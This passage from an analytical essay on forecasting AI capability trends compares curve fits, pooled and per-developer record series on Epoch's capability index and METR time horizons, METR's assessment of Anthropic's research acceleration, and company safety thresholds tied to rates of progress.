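A METR researcher replied in the comments that the data go back to 2019 and that the more extreme shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four curves still fit nearly equally well. None of them fit the visible kink around 2024 well. The reanalysis did not test a line with a break, the shape that fit best in Epoch AI's comparison.

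The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI's test rejects a single straight line for the whole period since 2023, while the reanalysis shows that the data from the kink onwards are not enough to determine the current shape of growth. The S-curve result is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's analysis, because Epoch AI did not include a similar curve among its candidates.

The choice is even harder because the newest measurements are uncertain, and the last few points largely determine whether a line appears to bend. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves to success against task length lowers recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks cuts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. Estimates for older models usually change much less. If time horizons double every 4.3 months, a 35% cut equals 2.7 months of progress.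 That barely changes the long-run slope, but it could make an upward bend appear or disappear.

The disagreement between the curves is tolerable for nearby thresholds. The straight line and the quadratic predict dates 10 months apart for reaching a one-month time horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year one. It is sensible to forecast with two or three of the near-tied curves, show the spread of dates, and be wary of any forecast that reaches much further ahead than the six months over which Epoch AI compared the curves.

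### Whether the units are equal steps

A slope of 14 points a year has a clear meaning only if every point represents the same amount of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI meets this condition. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, just as one football team can be better than another without being "twice as good". If hours were the true unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 5 hours, to Opus 4.6, with about 12, would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. If the logarithm of hours were the true unit, the same step would be a little over one doubling among many.

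For ECI, the spacing comes from the assumed S-curve between capability and score. The essay concedes that a different curve would change little, because ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the broad picture holds even without the spacing. The essay's main concern is the benchmarks themselves. Evaluators design new tests to separate the current leading models, so the tests change along with the models. The statistical model behind ECI can separate changes in the tests from changes in the models only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. The acceleration of 2024 could then be partly an artefact that affects both ECI and METR's measure.

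This objection is strong against claims about the speed of progress, because "twice as fast since 2024" means twice as many ECI points a year, and another equally defensible scale could give a different ratio. The objection is weaker against a forecast of when a model will pass a threshold. A model that passes 170 on one scale also passes the matching value on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, so the crossing date is the same.

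The forecast of that date still depends on the scale, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. The best defence of a straight line in ECI points is that it has predicted later records fairly well. That defence holds only while the benchmarks and their relation to real ability keep changing in the same way as before.

### The forecast for November 2026

Epoch AI used data from 1 September 2026, so models released after that date provide a fair test. A new record came almost at once. According to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a day later, US time. Astra went to selected organisations first and to ordinary subscribers over the following days, but this delay makes a difference of at most 0.2 points. The scores for the two September models come from Lee, and the score for Claude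 Fable 5.2 from Bogaart and colleagues.

| Model | Release | Trend that day | 90% interval | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 September | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 164 | −1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 166 | +0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 174 | +6.1 |

The forecast did well for September. Fable 5.2 is at the edge of the forecast interval, but its score of 174 is rounded, so it is impossible to tell whether it falls inside or outside. The trend would not have reached 174 until mid-April 2027, so at face value the model arrived five months early.

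However, the scores are not all on one scale. The November account that gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174 puts Astra at 169, three points higher than in September. Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian method described by Barry at about that time. Fable 5.2's score can be converted back to the September scale in several ways. Subtracting one point, the average shift for stronger models, gives 173. Subtracting Astra's three-point gain gives 171. The size of a point may also have changed, since Astra's lead over GPT-5 grew from 16 points to 19. Shrinking Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 in the same proportion gives about 170.

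Fable 5.2 probably belongs between 170 and 173 on the September scale, which is 2 to 5 points above the trend and inside the interval. The narrower interval from ordinary regression ended at about 170.5 and would probably have failed this test, so the extra work of redrawing the index seems to have been worthwhile. The treatment of perfect scores, which Tim H objected to, adds some doubt about any model this close to the maximum score on many benchmarks.

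GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Hong names it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on ECI, so it scores above GPT-6 Astra's 169 on the November scale, compared with a trend value of 168.2. Artificial Analysis also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. Its index uses different units and ranks some models in a different order from ECI. GPT-6 Astra shared the top of ECI with Claude Opus 5.5 in October, but on the Artificial Analysis index it scores about 57 to Opus 5.5's 59.

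An older forecast was also low. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 capability units a year to October 2028. Converted to ECI points, that line passes through about 167 in November 2026.

From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose at about 27 points a year if both scores are taken as published, and at about 18 if Fable 5.2 belongs at 170. Part of the apparent acceleration is therefore a change of scale, and most of the rest depends on one model. Before announcing another acceleration, it would be better to refit the trend from a single new download, compare it with the September line, and see whether the next few records also land above that line.

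### Using more than the records

Quantile regression is one way to avoid throwing away every model that failed to set a record. Ordinary regression estimates the average score at each date, while quantile regression estimates a line that a chosen share of models falls below, such as 95%. It does this by charging unequal prices for errors. With *u* as the actual score minus the predicted one, and τ as the chosen share, each model costs

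τu if u is positive, and (τ − 1)u if u is negative.

At τ = 0.95, a model one point above the line adds 19 times as much to the loss as a model one point below it, which pushes the line up towards the top of the field. One lucky record has much less influence, because raising a point that is already above the line doesn't move the line. However, the result depends on how many weak models evaluators test. If they add 100 weak models to a set of 100, the old 90th percentile becomes the 95th, although the frontier has not changed. The method suits a fixed group, such as each large developer's main releases, better than all the models on a benchmark hub.

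Another way to test for a trend is to look at how often new models set records. Records become rarer over time if there is no progress, but under steady progress each new model's chance of setting one settles at a constant level that depends on the size of the gain per release relative to the noise. With normally distributed noise, that chance is about 51% if each release improves on the last by half a standard deviation, and about 73% if it improves by a full standard deviation.

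The September table contains about 140 models released since 12 September 2024. In a random order, they would produce between five and six records on average, with a standard deviation of about two. They produced thirteen, seven of them in the second half of the period. This supports a real upward trend, and because it uses only the order of the scores, it doesn't assume that the units of the score are equal.

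A fuller version of the fit uses the probability of the whole sequence of releases. Each record contributes the probability of its exact score, and each other release contributes the probability of its own, lower score. The 20 models of summer 2026 would then lower the estimated trend, as they should. The difficulty is that the forecaster has to decide what each release was meant to be before looking at its score. A flagship that falls 2 points short of the record is some evidence of a slowdown, but a small, cheap model that falls 15 points short is no evidence of one.

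## Comparing the pooled series with each developer's own

A forecaster can check in hindsight how much pooling mattered by comparing the pooled series with the series that each developer's models would have produced alone.

1. Take one download of the scores and apply one set of entry rules to every developer, including those that never held a record.
2. Clean the developer labels. The September 2026 table lists three Gemini 2.0 models under "Google DeepMind,Google" and gives no developer for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a program that groups rows by exact label would miss them.
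3. Build each developer's running maximum M_d(t), loading its earlier models first.
4. Calculate the score gap for each day, M(t) − M_d(t).
5. Calculate the lag at each score *c*, T_d(c) − T(c), and average it over all the scores that the developer has reached.
6. Count the days on which each developer held the record.
7. Compare how fast the series grew between the same two dates.

The gap and the lag can't be negative, because every model in a developer's series is also in the pool. For the 700 days from 12 September 2024 to 13 August 2026, the Epoch AI table gives these results:

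| | Pooled | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days holding the record | – | 596 | 65 | 39 |
| Share of days | – | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Average score gap, points | – | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average lag, days | – | 4 | 89 | 92 |
| Growth, points a year | 13.5 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 15.6 |

Google DeepMind's average lag is too low because it leaves out scores that the company had not yet reached. The pooled series passed Google DeepMind's best score, 157.12, in early March 2026, five months before the company reached it, and then rose another 4 points.

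Excluding OpenAI's high-compute Pro models lowers its scores but doesn't change which days it holds the record, so its share stays the same. The start date matters more. The comparison begins on 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini overtook Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it leaves out the 84 days Sonnet had led. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 instead raises Anthropic's share to 15% and lowers OpenAI's to 82%.

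All of Anthropic's 65 days depend on Claude Fable 5's 0.77-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, but GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead in the earlier Epoch AI table. The record probabilities are a fairer guide than the day count. Once Claude Opus 5 came out in late July, Anthropic had two of the four leading models, and there was a 63% chance that one of them was the best of the four.

No fourth company held the record, so pooling only these three would have produced the same series. That was not certain in advance, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record in July 2025, and in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 157.33, was ahead of every Google DeepMind model.

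### Measuring how far behind a developer is

On 23 April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro raised the pooled series to 161.71. Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 155.93 a week earlier. The two models' 90% intervals do not overlap, so the 5.78-point gap was probably real. At 14 points a year, the gap equals five months of progress.

The release dates give much shorter lags. The pooled series passed 155.93 on 5 February, 70 days before Anthropic did. Anthropic reached 161.71 on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, 47 days after OpenAI. Reading the five-month figure as a forecast of when Anthropic would catch up would have given a date more than three months too late.

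Dividing the gap by the slope shows how long the trend would take to cover it, but a developer may progress faster or slower than the trend. It may already have a much stronger model in training, as Anthropic did in April. For scores the slower developer has already reached, it is therefore better to compare the actual dates. For newer scores, the gap divided by the slope is the only figure available, and "five months of trend" describes it more accurately than "five months behind".

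The lag at a single score can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, 0.03 points short of 150, so Anthropic's lag is 182 days at 150 but 109 days at 149.9. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 155 by 0.02 points, which raised the lag there from 56 days to 126. Both shortfalls are far smaller than the error in any score, so the average lag over many scores is more trustworthy than the lag at a round number.

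### How long leads last

Epoch AI found that no model has held the record for as long as four months since GPT-4's year-long lead. Companies keep the record for longer. OpenAI's three spells at the top lasted 200, 216 and 180 days, because seven of the twelve new records after o1-mini were OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models. The length of a model's lead therefore mostly shows how often the leading company releases something better. Estimating how soon a rival will match a new capability requires the lag between companies.

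### What a forecaster who followed one developer would have got wrong

A forecaster could have fitted a straight line to each series' records from 12 September 2024 to 31 December 2025 and used each line to predict the pooled maximum in 2026. The actual pooled maximum first passed 160 on 23 April 2026 and was 162.48 on 13 August.

| Line fitted to | Slope, points a year | Prediction for 13 August | Average daily error in 2026 | Predicted date of passing 160 |
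|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled records | 13.1 | 163.0 | 0.9 | 21 May |
| OpenAI's records | 13.2 | 163.2 | 0.8 | 15 May |
| Anthropic's records | 12.9 | 158.7 | 4.8 | 18 September |
| Google DeepMind's records | 18.9 | 167.7 | 2.4 | 16 March |

Using Anthropic's line would have put the crossing date almost five months too late, because the line started too low, though its slope was nearly right. Using Google DeepMind's line would have put the date five weeks too early, and the error was growing. That line was steep because the company had gone from well behind the frontier to the record in 14 months. The company did not keep up that pace, and by August its best model was more than 10 points below the line.

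OpenAI's line was as accurate as the pooled one, so pooling was no more accurate than choosing the right company. The advantage of pooling is that forecasters don't have to choose a company. Google DeepMind held the record on 1 December 2025, so a forecaster who followed the current leader would have picked its line, the steepest of the four.

This is a single test from a single starting date, and it uses scores from September 2026. A forecaster working in December 2025 would have had no score for GPT-5.2 Pro and a higher one for Gemini 3 Pro. Such revisions are too small to explain the poor results for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they could explain the difference between OpenAI's line and the pooled one.

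### When a change of leader looks like acceleration

The pooled series is always at least as high as each developer's own, but it doesn't necessarily grow faster. A developer that starts behind and catches up has to grow faster than the pooled series. That is why Anthropic and Google DeepMind both grew faster than the pooled series over the 700 days, although together they held the record on only 104 of those days.

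The pooled series can also speed up when no developer does. Suppose company A's best model scores 150 and its series gains 8 points a year, while company B's scores 143 and gains 15. After a year both are at 158, and B takes the lead. The pooled series then goes from gaining 8 points a year to gaining 15, although each company's rate has stayed constant. Changes of leader tend to make the pooled series appear to accelerate, because when developers improve at constant rates, one can overtake another only if it is improving faster.

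The same arithmetic applies to company revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 towards tenfold.

A forecaster can test for this effect by checking whether the developers' own series bend at the same date as the pooled series. The pooled series accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI's own series did. OpenAI's series rose by less than 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and by 25 points in the 19 months after o1-mini.

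In a November 2026 comment on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued that the slope of Anthropic's series did not increase in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. The comment suggests that both changes may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

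The September table supports the timing. Anthropic's series rose 15.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then 10.9 a year to Claude Opus 4.5, and then 23.2 a year to Claude Fable 5. But the size of the late speed-up depends mostly on Fable 5, which belongs to a new class of model above Opus. The Opus models alone gained 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5 and 17.5 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, which is only 1.3 times as fast. The proposed cause is harder to check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, so the proposed cause does not by itself explain why the large gains took another nine months or more to arrive.

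### The same check on METR's time horizons

OpenAI does not dominate METR's time horizons as it does ECI. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). GPT-5.2 took the record on 11 December with about 5.9 hours. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR puts at about 12 hours, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which METR puts at about 5.8 hours.

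Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR still put the public frontier at about 12 hours in a risk report covering the month to 16 March. That gives 112 days for a comparison:

| Record-holder, 24 November 2025 to 16 March 2026 | On ECI | On METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 days | 56 days |
| Anthropic | none | 56 days |
| Google DeepMind | 17 days | none |

The two measures therefore give different leaders for at least half of this period. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which favors models with the "Claudiness" profile of strong coding and weaker mathematics. METR's measurements are also imprecise. Its range for the 12-hour frontier was 5 to 61 hours, which includes GPT-5.2's estimate. Metavert notes that METR also lowered its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which was about 14.5 hours.

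Google DeepMind does worse on METR's measure in 2025 as well. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was 2.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4 on ECI. But as tdko pointed out in *tdko's shortform*, its time horizon was 39 minutes, about half of Opus 4's 80 minutes.

A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that OpenAI led on general benchmark scores for most of 2025, but not that it led on every dangerous skill. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI because of its ECI record would have missed Anthropic's lead in February 2026 when forecasting a threshold about long software or hacking tasks. A pooled series of time horizons would have included that lead.

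### What one developer's series can add

A company can test all its own models, including unreleased ones, with the same benchmarks and software. A pooled series from public scores has neither advantage. In its March risk report, METR judged that companies' best internal models probably had time horizons of 16 hours or more, compared with 12 hours for public ones. If horizons double every 4.3 months, that estimate puts internal models at least 54 days ahead.

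Anthropic's version of ECI, often shortened to AECI, is the best-known example. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, because the two indexes use different benchmarks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 paper by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), gives approximate values from the card's chart. Four of those models also have scores in the September table:

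| Model | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 122 | 126.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 138 | 141.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 149.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 154.98 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 161 | no score |

AECI is 3 to 5 points lower for each of the four models. A straight line through the pairs of scores converts Mythos Preview's 161 to about 164 on Epoch AI's scale. In a series that includes limited releases, Mythos Preview would have set a record on 7 April without the conversion and lost it to GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later. At 164, it would have kept the record until the end of the table, and Anthropic's total would have risen from 65 days to 128.

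The conversion is rough because it extends a line through four points well beyond the last of them and assumes that Anthropic's benchmarks measure Mythos Preview in the same way as earlier models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate AECI relative to independent tests. It also suggests that the jump to Mythos Preview may be temporary if it came from an unusually large amount of computing. Claude Fable 5, from the same class, scored 162.48 in June, which is consistent with a large jump but slightly below the converted figure.

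### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR used AECI to investigate whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

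Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, in which case comparing them with other developers' models understates its progress.

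Judging by the public scores, catching up also seems to play a part. Anthropic held the ECI record on 29 February 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, and again on 9 June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, so its own series and the pooled series rose by the same 36 points between those dates. But Anthropic fell behind in the middle, so its series rose more slowly than the pooled one at first and faster later, as it caught up.

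| Growth in ECI points a year | Early 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to 9 June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Pooled | 14.8 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

The contrast resembles the one METR found with AECI. A company that loses the lead and regains it will always show a larger speed-up than the pool over such a period, even if nobody tunes models to benchmarks. Both ratios also depend on the end date. If the later period runs to 13 August, after two months without a new record, they fall to 1.4 and 1.0.

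The rules for including models also matter for a single company's series. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with only public models, with only Opus models, and with the largest model available at each time. A one-off jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well. In two cases, an unreleased model had the same date as a public one and scored 1.6 or 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at AECI's recent rate of 29 points a year, so access to internal models added little warning time in those cases.

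According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could help other developers move faster, is plausible, but the redactions make the most detailed single-developer series much harder to verify than the public pool.

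### Safety thresholds based on a company's own trend

Some safety rules depend on one company's rate of progress, so applying them requires that company's own series. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 sets a threshold at twice the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions to research, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. OpenAI's policy sets one at a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

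Anterola and colleagues show that doubling the rate of progress for a year and multiplying it by five for "several months" add the same extra progress if "several months" means three. Doubling the rate for a year adds one year of progress at the old rate, since (2 − 1) × 1 = 1, and a fivefold rate for a quarter of a year adds the same, since (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, sustained for a year, would add 0.9 years, while the ratio of 1.4 with all developers included would add 0.4. Anthropic therefore looks close to the one-year mark on its own series but less than halfway there on the pooled series. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them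 was low.

As a common minimum, Anterola and colleagues propose a fivefold rate over at least three months. They measure a company's recent progress as

r = (C_n − C_{n−k}) / (t_n − t_{n−k}),

where C_n is the score of its newest record model, t_n is that model's release date, and *k* counts back to the latest of the company's earlier record models that is at least three months older. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times a baseline rate, r₀, which comes from a trend fitted to its own models over a fixed period. A baseline that kept moving would absorb a gradual acceleration and might never trigger the alarm.

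Mythos Preview is compared with Claude Opus 4.5 because Opus 4.6 was only two months old. The AECI score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.7, well short of 5. The same method gives a ratio of 1.4 for Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's public scale, with Opus 4.6 as the earlier model.

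Anterola and colleagues also mention taking the baseline from the industry-wide frontier. For Anthropic this changes little, because its own series rose 15.5 points a year during the baseline period and the pooled series rose 16.3. Also using the pooled series to measure recent progress lowers Fable 5's ratio from 1.4 to 1.1. But that would defeat the purpose of a company threshold, because a lagging company could speed up its research fivefold without raising the pooled series.

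The rule's main weakness is its baseline, which depends heavily on the dates chosen because one company releases few record models in a year. The paper suggests 2024 as a possible baseline period. OpenAI's series rose at 4.4 points a year from April to August 2024, but at 21.8 from April to December, after the first reasoning models came out. A fivefold acceleration would mean 22 points a year on the first baseline and 109 on the second. The pooled series has the same problem less severely, with rates of 7.3 and 21.8. A regulator that adopted this rule would need to fix the exact dates and models of each company's baseline, and publish the result under at least one alternative baseline.
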